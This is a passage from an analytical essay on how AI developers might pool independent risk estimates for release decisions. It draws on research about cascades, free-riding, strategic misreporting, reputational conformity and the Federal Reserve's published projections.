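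The developer at 20% may have misread its results, or it may have run the only test that could detect the danger. Suppose 5% of systems like this one have a hidden flaw that raises the risk from 2% to 20%. A certain test detects the flaw in 80% of the systems that have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. If only one developer ran the test and got a positive result, the chance that the system has the flaw is 46%, and the overall risk is about 10%. If all five ran the test independently and the other four found nothing, the chance of a flaw is 0.2% and the overall risk is about 2%.

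Four low estimates and one high one could come from either situation, so the group can't tell which it faces by applying a formula to the numbers. It has to know what each developer tested. A sensible agreement might require the other developers to repeat the test behind any estimate several times the median before anyone releases the system.

### Reporting two estimates

A developer's own estimate can be very different from its all-things-considered estimate, which also takes account of others' views. The EA Forum wiki entry *Independent impression* traces this distinction to a comment by Rolf Nelson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they had factored in everyone else's. According to the entry, Gregory Lewis later called the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

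Confusing a developer's own estimate with its revised opinion leads to double counting. Suppose one developer's own estimate is 1% and another's is 7%. Their mean is 4%, which is above the 3% limit. If the second developer hears the first one's estimate and revises its own to 4%, while the first keeps its estimate, the mean of their latest opinions is 2.5% and the release goes ahead. The first developer's evidence now has three quarters of the weight, because it counts once directly and again through the second developer's revised opinion.

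*Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper about this kind of judgment, describes two equally good doctors who reach opposite diagnoses. After they compare notes, the humbler doctor suspends judgment and the other does not budge. A patient who hears only their final opinions would side with the stubborn doctor, although the original diagnoses were evenly balanced. Similarly, if developers pooled their all-things-considered estimates, which already take one another's views into account, the developer that listened least would have the most influence. Pooling their own estimates avoids this, although the paper notes that a simple average is still not ideal, because some judges are more reliable than others and their errors may overlap.

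All-things-considered estimates are still worth reporting alongside developers' own estimates. If the developer whose own estimate is 20% drops to 6% after hearing from the others, it presumably suspects that it made a mistake. If it drops only to 19%, it probably thinks the others missed something, and they have more reason to look at its tests. In both cases, 20% is the estimate that goes into the pool.

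A developer that now believes 6% can still be sincere in reporting 20%, in the sense Barnett describes in *Philosophy Without Belief*. Barnett defends philosophers who argue for a view even though disagreement from many capable colleagues has led them to consider it probably wrong. Barnett thinks they can be sincere because, unlike a debater assigned a side, they are defending the conclusion their own reasoning led them to. The developer's 20% also comes from its own reasoning, but reporting it would mislead readers unless the developer made clear which estimate it was.

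### Acting against one's own estimate

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance offers one way to explain how a developer can consider a system beneficial, yet withhold it because the group says so, without contradicting itself. For Cohen, belief is an involuntary disposition that comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. He defines accepting a proposition as having a policy of including it "among one's premisses for deciding what to do or think" in a particular context (quoted in Frankish 2004, *The premising machine*). The standard example is a lawyer who believes a client is guilty but accepts in court that the client is innocent.

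A risk estimate comes in degrees, and developers cannot simply choose what to believe about it. A release decision, however, is yes or no, and they can agree on the premise behind it. Cohen's 1992 book, *An essay on belief and acceptance*, raises a similar question about whether a jury's verdict should express what its members believe or what they accept as a premise. A group of developers could publish both their risk estimates, as what they believe, and their release decision, as what they accept.

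A developer can also accept different things for different decisions. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context but not in another. The developer at 20% could accept that the risk is within the limit when deciding whether to obstruct a rival's release, but rely on its own estimate when choosing what to test next or how to prepare for an emergency. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter applies the distinction between acceptance and belief to cases in which people seem to have moral reasons to believe something against the evidence. Soter suggests that such cases concern what people accept, so they do not have to distort their beliefs.

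#### Why it can be rational

The distinction shows that a developer can defer in action without contradicting itself, but deferring may still be unwise. Barnett's example of a logic team shows how deference can make a group less accurate. Five players each solve a problem with two possible answers, and the team submits the majority's answer. The best player is right 90% of the time and each of the others 75%, with independent errors. The team is right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, but only 90% of the time if everyone copies the best player.

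A player who disagrees with the best player should therefore think that their own answer is probably wrong, but may still do well to vote for it. Their vote matters only when the other four are split two against two, which means that two other players have independently reached the same answer as them. With exactly these figures, the evidence is then evenly balanced, so one player could copy the best player without making the team less accurate. But if two players copy, the best player effectively controls three of the five votes, and the team's accuracy drops to 90%.

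Copying the best player's answer is sometimes better than voting for one's own. If the best player were right 99% of the time and the others 60%, the team would be right only 82% of the time if everybody voted independently, so it should let the best player decide. Copying is also better if the ordinary players tend to fail on the same problems as the best one, since their votes would rarely correct the best player's mistakes.

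Developers that separate reporting from action differ slightly, because they report their own view before following the group's decision, but their reason is similar. A developer that knows a majority vote is more reliable than its own estimate can follow the vote without acting against its judgment about which policy works best. Bostrom and colleagues add that the model does not depend on one moral theory. A rule consequentialist, who judges actions by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, could treat deference as a genuine moral principle. Others could treat it as a guideline for doing what is best when their own judgment is unreliable.

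### Rational individuals and rational groups

The logic team illustrates the more general claim that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one, which philosophers call the independence thesis. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, in *The Independence Thesis* (2011), tested it with a mathematical model of scientists who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain results, such as testing competing theories. Each scientist sees their own results and those of certain colleagues. A method of choosing succeeds if the chance of picking the best action approaches certainty over time.

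A method can provably succeed for a scientist working alone but fail when everyone in a group uses it. For example, a scientist who experiments less as more results arrive from colleagues will, when working alone, explore for long enough to find the best theory, but a group of such scientists may all stop exploring too early and get stuck on a worse one.

The reverse can happen with scientists who each have a favourite theory. Each tries their favourite now and then, but otherwise uses whichever theory has worked best so far. Any of them could get stuck on a worse theory if they worked alone. As a group they eventually find the best one, provided every theory has at least one supporter who keeps testing it, because the others learn from that supporter's results.

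These theorems describe what scientists do in the very long run, not what they believe. They also depend on the definition of success. If a method counts as successful only when it succeeds whatever one's colleagues do, then a group whose members all use successful methods will succeed too. But even by this stricter standard, a successful group can consist of members whose methods would fail individually.

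Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of claims that real groups succeed because their members are irrational. They suggest treating information cascades as a matter of cooperation in the search for knowledge. On that view, a developer that reports its own estimate gives the others evidence they would lose if it repeated the majority's opinion, so reporting it isn't irrational stubbornness.

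#### Disagreement that lasts long enough

Zollman used simulations to study how much disagreement a scientific community needs. The simulated scientists chose between two methods and learned from their own and their neighbours' results. Communities settled on the worse method more often when everyone saw all the results than when each scientist saw only their own and two neighbours' results. When everyone saw all the results, a few misleading early ones could persuade the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

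Strong initial opinions also protected the better method, because scientists were slower to give it up. But when scientists had both strong opinions and little information, many communities failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that the aim should be transient diversity, disagreement that lasts long enough for people to explore the options properly and then ends. *Better than best* reports a related result from newer simulations, in which groups whose members follow a randomly chosen better solution can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one.

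Zollman's two methods had success rates of 50% and 49.9%, and later research suggests that limiting communication helps mainly with hard problems like this one. The best-known historical example is also disputed. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, which reportedly led researchers to neglect the correct theory that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers. A more recent analysis of the medical literature concluded that the episode doesn't show that too much communication caused this neglect.

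In both models, diversity is useful in what people test, because it produces evidence the group would otherwise lack. If developers defer on releases and also give up their separate lines of research, their estimates will soon rest on the same evidence, even if they report them honestly. They should therefore defer only on decisions that affect everyone, such as releasing a system, and remain free to investigate dangers that others dismiss, as long as they can do so safely.

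*Value of independence between experts* adds that no purely formal proof can show that more autonomous experts are more reliable. The paper instead argues that a group is less likely to accept a false hypothesis if its members examine it from a wider range of critical viewpoints.

### When others' evidence changes one's own estimate

A developer that has heard good evidence against its estimate may no longer seem to have an estimate of its own. *Six Roles for Inclination* addresses this by separating evidence about the question from evidence about what other people think. A person's own view is their current assessment of only the evidence about the question.

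A developer's own estimate is the answer its own tests and analysis suggest. The developer can report this estimate even if it learned a rival's verdict before running any tests. The estimate may also differ from what the developer thinks the evidence supports. For example, a developer that greatly trusts a rival may conclude that the evidence probably supports the rival's answer, even though its own analysis keeps giving a different one.

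The paper's examples involve logic problems, but they also apply to developers. Suppose a developer's own test puts a risk at 20%, and a rival reports 2% without explaining why. The developer may well conclude that its test is unreliable, but only because the rival disagrees. If it sets that disagreement aside, it has no reason to doubt the test, so its own estimate remains 20%.

Suppose instead that the disagreement prompts the developer to check its work, and it finds a programming error that had inflated the result. Its own estimate is now the corrected figure, 3%. The rival's opinion prompted the check, but the developer can justify the new figure without mentioning that opinion. A developer's own estimate can therefore change in response to evidence and arguments, but not in response to the mere fact that others disagree.

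In practice, evidence can be hard to separate from opinion. If a rival says it searched for a danger for a month and found nothing, that is partly evidence and partly an opinion about whether the search was good enough. Sharing evidence also makes developers' errors overlap, as in the earlier case where they all relied on one public test.

Developers could record one estimate before any exchange, another after sharing their evidence, and an all-things-considered estimate at the end. If the estimates converged mostly at the second stage, new evidence and arguments brought the group together. If they converged mostly at the last stage, the developers were mostly deferring to one another, and their agreement adds little to what the second estimates already showed.

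### Complying with a decision one thinks catastrophic

Suppose the five developers had agreed to use the median. The release would go ahead although one of them puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and that developer might feel complicit if it complied. This objection is weaker if the rule permits release without requiring it, because the worried developer can then hold back its own system and has only agreed not to obstruct the others. When the rule forbids release, the optimistic developers have to give way, and they lose the benefit they expected from the system.

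The separation also means that the worried developer has to report its 20% estimate, and if the reports are public, governments and customers can act on the warning. This is an important advantage over deference in belief, under which the developer might move its estimate towards 2% and nobody would hear of its concern.

The objection is stronger if the others need the dissenter's help, such as its safety tools or computing power. An agreement could let a developer withhold help from a project it considers catastrophic. But if the project cannot go ahead without that help, the exemption works as a veto, and the most pessimistic developer decides the outcome.

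A dissenter should also ask how likely it is to be right. In the cascade example, each signal is right 70% of the time. If four developers independently find a system beneficial and one finds it harmful, the chance that the dissenter is right is only 7%. But if three of the four copied the other one, there are only two independent signals, which cancel out, and the chance is 50%. The case for complying is therefore much weaker if the majority has been herding.

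A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. The guru's view then looks like a majority view, and anyone who acts against it looks like a unilateralist, even if the other 10% reached the opposite conclusion from many different starting points.

Whether a developer should defer also depends on the majority's aims. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity could help already powerful groups coordinate against everyone else. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, where society benefits if each boss is ready to leave. A developer therefore has much less reason to defer when it has good grounds to think the others are protecting their joint profits than when it merely reads the evidence differently.

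### Dissenters who were right

A well-known counterexample to the principle of conformity is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study showing how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the study presumably thought leaking it would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, as the principle suggests, he would have kept it secret. The working paper also mentions Galileo, who by the same reasoning should have stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun when the Catholic Church told him to.

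*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds more examples, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. The post argues that group loyalty, punishment and the instinct to conform already discourage people from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would mostly hold back progress. It accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for more caution, but recommends basing the case for caution on the specific harms in those areas.

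Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may mislead, because people remember the dissenters who succeeded better than those who did harm. They also suggest that the right electorate for Ellsberg's decision may have included people without security clearances, many of whom would probably have supported the leak. In the working paper, they consider whether humanity was simply lucky. Many separate acts of defiance may amount to one large bet on science and innovation, which paid off but might not have been wise given what people knew at the time.

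These replies don't prove that conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. But several of the examples are weaker objections to separating action from reporting than to conformity in general. Galileo's main offence was to investigate and publish, which the separation would encourage. Petrov's case is closer to that of a developer that declines to release its own system, which it may always do if the group's rule permits release but doesn't require it. Tubman disagreed with slaveholders about values, which pooling risk estimates cannot settle. A commenter on the post summed up the compromise as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and argued that agreement is stronger evidence when people have seriously considered that the group might be wrong.

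Ellsberg remains a difficult case because disclosing what he knew was itself the act his colleagues opposed. An AI developer could face the same problem if its risk estimate depends on a discovery that would be dangerous to publish, such as a new way to misuse a model. It could often report the estimate without the discovery, but other developers couldn't tell whether its 20% was a mistake or a real warning unless someone they trusted examined the evidence in confidence.

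## Whether a developer that defers keeps a judgment of its own

A developer can report its own estimate only if it still forms one. Careful assessment takes time and money, and a developer that will follow the group's decision anyway has less reason to do it. Its view may also drift towards the decisions it keeps carrying out, until it no longer disagrees with them.

### Why a developer might stop assessing

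List and Pettit (2003), in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, argue that Condorcet's jury theorem can undermine itself. Once people learn that a majority of independent judges is more reliable than any one of them, they have a reason to rely on the others. The argument is strongest when judging takes effort, and it then has four premises:

- Each member could form an independent judgment that is more likely to be right than wrong.
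- Doing so is costly.
- Each member wants the group to be right but doesn't care much about being right personally.
- One member's vote rarely changes the result.

A member of a group is better off saving the effort of judging carefully, because the group will probably be right anyway if the others are careful, and one careful vote will probably be wasted if they aren't. If every member reasons this way, the group has no independent judgments left to pool.

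Suppose five developers vote on whether a system is safe enough to release. A developer that pays $10 million for an evaluation votes correctly 70% of the time, and one that doesn't can only guess. Each developer values a correct group decision at $100 million and a wrong one at nothing. Its evaluation matters only if the other four split evenly, which happens 26.5% of the time if they have all run evaluations (6 × 0.7² × 0.3²). In that case, evaluating raises the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 70%, so the evaluation is worth

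0.265 × 0.2 × $100 million = $5.3 million

to the developer that pays for it. If the other four guess, they split evenly more often, 37.5% of the time, and the evaluation is worth $7.5 million. Neither figure covers the cost. The table shows what one developer can expect on average, after paying for any evaluation.

| | The other four evaluate | The other four guess |
|---|---|---|
| This developer evaluates | $73.7 million | $47.5 million |
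| This developer guesses | $78.4 million | $50 million |

Guessing pays better in both columns, but if all five developers guess, each gets $50 million instead of $73.7 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The evaluation is worth about $26 million to the five developers together, and probably far more to the rest of the world. If there were 15 developers and all of them evaluated, an evaluation would be worth only $1.2 million to the developer that paid for it.

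Instead of guessing, a developer could copy one of the other four. Either way, the group's accuracy would fall from 83.7% to 78.4%, but copying is harder to notice. List and Pettit point out that people who don't know about the copying will think the majority has more evidence behind it than it does.

A developer that cares about its own record has a reason to copy the majority even when evaluation is free, because the majority is right more often than the developer is. That reason weakens if the developer suspects that the others are copying too, since their agreement is then a worse guide to the truth. The same suspicion doesn't weaken the motive to copy to save money. In the example, evaluating doesn't pay whatever the others do.

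The example leaves out other reasons to run tests. A developer has to find faults in its own system before customers do, and it may have to satisfy regulators. Free-riding is therefore a bigger threat to work that mainly benefits the group, such as checking a rival's system or investigating a danger that nobody else takes seriously.

#### Costly evidence in theory and in the laboratory

Free-riding can also occur when developers decide in turn. In the cascade model, every developer after the first skips its tests even if they cost very little. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the group can then do worse than if its members had never observed one another. Suppose the first developer is right 70% of the time, and the others learn of its choice from a news report that is wrong 5% of the time. If they follow the report, they are right 68% of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05). Their own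 tests would raise this to 70%, but they will skip them if the tests cost more than 2% of what a correct decision is worth to them. Each saves money, but the group becomes less accurate and its members make the same mistakes.

People don't free-ride as much as these models predict. *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* (2004) describes an experiment in which participants decided in turn and could buy a signal at a small cost. In theory only the first participant should have bought one, but the group bought far more.

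*Voting with endogenous information acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2017) tested group voting with 368 participants at the University of Pittsburgh. Each group decided by majority whether its jar was red or blue, and every member earned 100 points if the group was right. Before voting, each member could give up 8 points to see a ball that matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. The last column shows how accurate the groups would have been if every member had done this.

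| Group size | Share predicted to buy | Share who bought | Group accuracy | Accuracy if all had bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 58% | 64.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 0% | 51% | 71% | 87.4% |
| 13 | 0% | 46% | 76% | 93.8% |

Larger groups were more accurate, although theory predicted that they would do no better than chance. But they also fell further short of the accuracy they could have reached. When the ball always matched the jar, free-riding was closer to the prediction, and the share who bought evidence fell from 82% in groups of three to 56% in groups of seven. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that people bought too much of the unreliable evidence because they disliked risk and made some errors. A company with a budget to defend might weigh costs and benefits more strictly than these participants did.

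Developers would also face one another repeatedly, but this may not help. Seebauer and Großer (2017), in *Standing versus Ad Hoc Committees with Costly Information Acquisition*, found that committees with fixed membership performed even worse than committees whose membership changed. They attribute the poor results to members' limited feedback about how much effort the others had made. Developers should therefore disclose which tests they ran along with their estimates, so that the others can see who did the work.

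The five developers in the example could also split the cost of every evaluation. Each would then pay only $2 million towards its own, less than the $5.3 million it gains, so all five would have reason to evaluate. They would still need to check that nobody spent the money on a careless evaluation.

### Investors who relied on credit ratings

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks sold complex securities backed by home mortgages, and rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) graded their safety. According to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, investors often relied heavily on these grades to decide what to buy. Without the grades, each investor would have had to investigate every product for itself.

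The International Organisation of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, found that too many investors had used credit ratings as their only method of assessing risk, according to *Iosco blames widespread credulity for credit crisis*. When these investors suddenly lost confidence in the rating agencies, they had no independent guidance, and the market for the rated securities broke down. IOSCO also worried that some agencies had relied on information that looked questionable. Many regulators made a similar mistake to the investors' by assuming that top-rated securities would remain easy to sell, as the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission acknowledged in testimony quoted in Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*.

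An individual investor could reasonably use ratings, because one expert assessment shared by many buyers costs much less than hundreds of separate investigations. But investors had few other opinions to compare with the agencies', and the agencies had a reason to give optimistic ratings. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, analysts at Moody's and S&P knew that mortgage risks were rising, but accurate ratings would have reduced the agencies' profits.

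AI developers are better placed than most of those investors, because they have the expertise to run their own tests. They could lose that advantage if they relied on a shared evaluator and let their own teams shrink. A developer that later doubted the evaluator's work might be unable to check it.

### Whether belief follows action

A developer that keeps paying for tests could still lose its independent view. Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance explains how a developer can carry out a decision it disagrees with, but the disagreement might not last. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they act against a belief, and they often relieve the discomfort by changing the belief.

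Much of the evidence for this comes from induced-compliance experiments, in which people argue for something they oppose. The classic result is that they move towards the position they argued for, but mainly if they felt free to refuse. If the same is true of developers, those that agree voluntarily to defer might come to adopt the views they defer to. But many of the original experiments were very small. One from 1983 had ten people in each group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

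Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that experiment with improvements. They recruited 4,898 people, mainly students, through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most universities the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which students strongly opposed. Experimenters told one group to write arguments for the rise. They asked a second group to do the same but stressed that participants could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Everyone then rated their support for the rise from 1 to 9.

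The classic effect did not appear. Students who felt freer to refuse rated the rise 2.60 on average, compared with 2.66 for those who had simply received instructions. But both groups supported it slightly more than the students who wrote about other policies, whose average of 2.14 was about a quarter of a standard deviation below 2.60.

Critics objected that students in the low-choice group still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the replication team reply that several earlier studies reported the classic effect although their low-choice groups felt even freer. They agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove the whole theory.

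It is also unclear why arguing for the rise made students support it slightly more. They felt more conflicted than the students who wrote about other policies, as dissonance theory predicts, but those who felt most conflicted supported the rise less. The students may have found some of their own arguments persuasive. If so, a developer could reduce the drift by not asking staff who oppose a decision to write the public case for it.

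The students wrote for no more than five minutes and gave their ratings immediately afterwards, so we can learn little from the experiment about the effects of deferring for years. List and Pettit describe an opposing tendency, in which people in a minority may decide that the majority is less competent than they had thought, because they find it hard to give up their own view. They call this a "happy flaw" because it keeps judgments independent. It would also help to explain why the views of the AI forecasters in the earlier tournament hardly converged.

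#### When the staff changes

A company's judgment can change even if none of its employees change their minds. Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 safety researchers think the group accepts too much risk. Each year 30% of these dissenters leave, compared with 10% of the other researchers. If 30% of the replacements are also dissenters, the group has 17 dissenters after five years. If the developer instead hires dissenters in proportion to their share of its current staff, it has 13 after five years, and the number keeps falling.

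These rates are invented, but dissenters do leave. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that the company had come to prioritize products over safety. His move to Anthropic kept his judgment in the industry, although OpenAI lost it. Moves like this could increase disagreement between developers while making each one more uniform internally. Pooling the companies' estimates would still capture some of that disagreement, unless the dissenters left the industry or all joined the same company.

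A developer could look for this kind of drift by recording its researchers' individual estimates of the risk each year, including those of people who are leaving. If the overall estimate fell mainly because the most worried people had left, the developer would have no new evidence that the risk was lower.

### Protecting estimates before developers share them

The simplest protection is for each developer to keep its first estimate secret until all the others have submitted theirs. The best evidence comes from the website Estimize, whose consensus became more accurate after it hid other people's forecasts until users had made their own. Cascades can be remedied in a similar way, by keeping early deciders from seeing one another's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a moderate cost of observing others can have a similar benefit.

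But a developer can seal an estimate without having put much work into it. List and Pettit warn that members of a large committee may vote without much thought if nobody will question them about their reasons. Secrecy also prevents members from testing one another's arguments, but developers can avoid this problem by opening the estimates and discussing them before they decide.

List and Pettit doubt that secrecy can work in a scientific community, where people publish their judgments one after another. AI developers also release systems at different times. A developer that has watched three rivals release similar systems can no longer make a secret first estimate of the risk that is free of their influence. To keep their estimates independent, developers would have to estimate the risk of a capability before any of them had released a system with it.

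#### Repeated anonymous estimates

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, adds discussion while trying to limit the influence of status. Experts submit estimates and reasons anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers started between 50 and 5,000 and ended between about 170 and 360, but nobody could check whether the final answers were more accurate.

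Experiments on questions with known answers are fairly encouraging. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat averages of separate estimates in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. But many of these studies asked students about general facts, which is very different from asking rival companies about a catastrophe that has never happened.

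Anonymity would also be hard to preserve with only five developers, because the reasons behind an estimate could easily reveal whose it was. Feedback that consists only of numbers can also cause herding. The coordinator should therefore circulate reasons and test results, and keep the first-round estimates for pooling in case the later ones converge without good reason.

#### Assigned dissent

A group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against its preferred decision. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than an expert recommendation that nobody challenged. But experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001 found that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. A devil's advocate can also leave the others more confident, because they feel they have considered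 the objections.

Assigned dissent is therefore a poor replacement for a developer that believes the risk is 20%. It is more useful when all five developers agree and nobody has looked hard for a reason to disagree. The assigned dissenter should have the time and money to run new tests, because an objection based only on existing evidence adds little to what the group knows.

#### Different methods and funders

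Developers can also use assessors that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. By the earlier formula, five assessors whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth more than any number with a correlation of 0.6, so finding assessors with different methods can help more than hiring more that use the same one. The correlation is hard to measure because assessors can compare their errors only on questions that someone eventually answers.

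Different methods won't help much if every assessor depends on the developer's goodwill for its next contract. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

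AI developers could pay into a similar fund, but rechecking their risk estimates would be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because nobody can directly measure a 2% chance of catastrophe. The fund's managers could repeat the tests behind an estimate, but they would still have to judge what the results implied. If they always hired assessors who shared their assumptions, they would create a new source of shared error, so several separately managed funds would be safer.

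## Whether a developer will report its estimate honestly

Even a developer that has carefully formed its own estimate may report a different one. If the report will influence a release decision, the developer can push the decision its way by exaggerating. If people will judge its competence by the report, it may report a figure close to everyone else's. If the report will influence nothing, the developer has no reason to exaggerate, but it has little reason to report carefully, or at all.

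### Exaggerating to influence the decision

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender can lie without penalty and nobody can check the claim. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message, when the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges its information falls in.

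Suppose one developer knows the risk a system poses, while the group knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The group chooses safeguards to match its best guess of the risk. The developer is more cautious than the group and wants it to act as if the risk were one percentage point higher than it is. If the group took reports at face value, the developer would report a 3% risk as 4%. The group would learn to subtract a point, the developer would start adding two, and soon the group could no longer infer the exact risk from the reported figure.

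A vaguer report can still be believable. If the developer reveals only whether the risk is above or below 3%, the group assumes the middle of the range, which is 1.5% for a low report and 6.5% for a high one. A developer that finds exactly 3% wants the group to assume 4%, which is equally far from 1.5% and 6.5%, so it gains nothing by lying. If it finds a lower risk it prefers the low report, and if it finds a higher risk it prefers the high one, so it reports honestly in both cases.

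The developer can credibly report finer ranges as the two sides' aims converge. If it wanted the group to add only half a point, it could distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 1.3% and 4.7%. If it wanted the group to add 2.5 points or more, the group could learn nothing from its report. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and messages are worthless when one side's gain is the other's loss.

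An AI developer gains by understating the risk of its own system and overstating the risk of a rival's, which biases its estimates. Its estimate of a capability's risk would be more credible if it made the estimate before anyone knew which developer would release that capability first.

Some of what developers report is also easier to check than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. A test result is close to the verifiable end because another developer can repeat the test, while an estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe is much closer to cheap talk. If developers had to submit their test records with their estimates, the others could at least see when an estimate was far from the evidence, and they could treat a missing result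 as bad news.

#### What one false report can achieve

The pooling rule determines how much a developer can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five developers estimate the risk of a system at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 4%, and they have agreed to allow its release if the pooled estimate is 3% or lower. The mean and the median are both 2%, so either would allow the release. But if the developer at 4% reports 10%, the mean rises to 3.2% and the group withholds the system. The median stays at 2% however high that developer's report is, because the middle estimate is still 2%.

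The others could respond by understating the risk, but they can't report less than 0%. Even if all four reported 0%, the worried developer could block the release by reporting anything above 15%, so under the mean any developer willing to exaggerate enough has a veto. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because a report close to zero can pull it down almost without limit. In the earlier example with estimates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 20%, the geometric mean was 3.3%. The most optimistic developer could have lowered it to 2.9% and secured the release by reporting 0.5% instead of 1%.

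The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that when the median is used, participants can't gain by misreporting their views if each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own. A developer whose estimate is above the median can change the median only by reporting a figure below it, which moves the result further from the developer's estimate.

A developer with other motives can still manipulate the median when opinion is closely divided. In the earlier example, only three of the five estimates were below the limit. One of the developers at 2% could have blocked a rival's product by reporting 4%, which would have raised the median to 4%. When four are below the limit, blocking the product takes two dishonest developers. The median also gives developers little reason to be precise, since a developer above the limit has the same effect whether it reports 4% or 40%.

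Requiring unanimity may make developers less likely to report honestly. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2008), in *A Note on Preference Uncertainty and Communication in Committees*, summarise research suggesting that when committee members don't know one another's biases, they are more likely to tell the truth under voting rules other than unanimity. They caution that uncertainty about biases doesn't necessarily make the group better off. Even so, the finding is another argument against giving every developer a veto.

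### Staying close to the crowd

A developer that cares about its reputation may distort its estimate in a different way. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) models a committee in which competent members always read the evidence correctly and incompetent members learn nothing from it. Nobody knows for certain which members are competent. The members all want to look competent, and the model predicts they will hide their disagreements from the public.

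Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of being competent, and an incompetent one is right half the time by luck. If they agree, an outsider should raise the chance that each is competent to 60%. If they disagree, at least one of them must be incompetent, and the chance for each falls to 33%. Both therefore look better if they agree, even if nobody finds out who was right.

Reputation can also favour conformity when the truth does come out. In a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, competent managers tend to see the same evidence, so they can all be misled together. A manager therefore looks less competent after making a mistake alone than after making one that everyone else made too, which can be put down to bad luck. A manager who sees a colleague choose first may ignore their own evidence and copy that choice to avoid being wrong alone. This differs from an information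 cascade, in which people copy others because they want to be right.

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes a 2006 model by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen in which experts who know nothing about their own ability stay close to the conventional view, while those who know it well may exaggerate their private evidence to look more certain. A study published in 2000 found that inexperienced stock analysts strayed less from the consensus than experienced ones.

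No AI developer has a track record of predicting catastrophes, so the model suggests that they would conform. But a company that presents itself as unusually careful might gain by reporting a higher risk than it believes exists. A developer that believes the risk is 20% could report 5% to avoid looking alarmist or 40% to block a release, and readers who saw only the reported figure would not know whether to adjust it up or down.

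### Reports that affect nothing

The group might get more honest reports by ignoring them when it makes its decision, since this would remove the motive to exaggerate. But the reports may also be less well informed, because a developer that wanted a better decision would gain nothing by making a careful estimate, and the free-riding problem would get worse. If the reports were public, developers would still face pressure to conform, because customers and regulators would judge them by their figures.

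### The Federal Reserve's experience

The closest long-running parallel is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. Its 19 participants are the central bank's seven governors and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. The voters usually agree, and since 2012 the Fed has published each participant's interest-rate projections four times a year without names.

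These projections can reveal disagreement that the vote hides. In June 2026, nine participants thought the Fed would need to raise rates by the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut, as Saphir (2026) reports in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*. At the same meeting, the new chair, Kevin Warsh, organised a unanimous consensus, according to The Business Times' *Kevin Warsh kicks off US Fed chief tenure with sweeping review* (2026). Every member may still have voted in line with their own estimate, because the vote set the current rate, and a member could sensibly vote to hold it steady in June while expecting to raise it by December.

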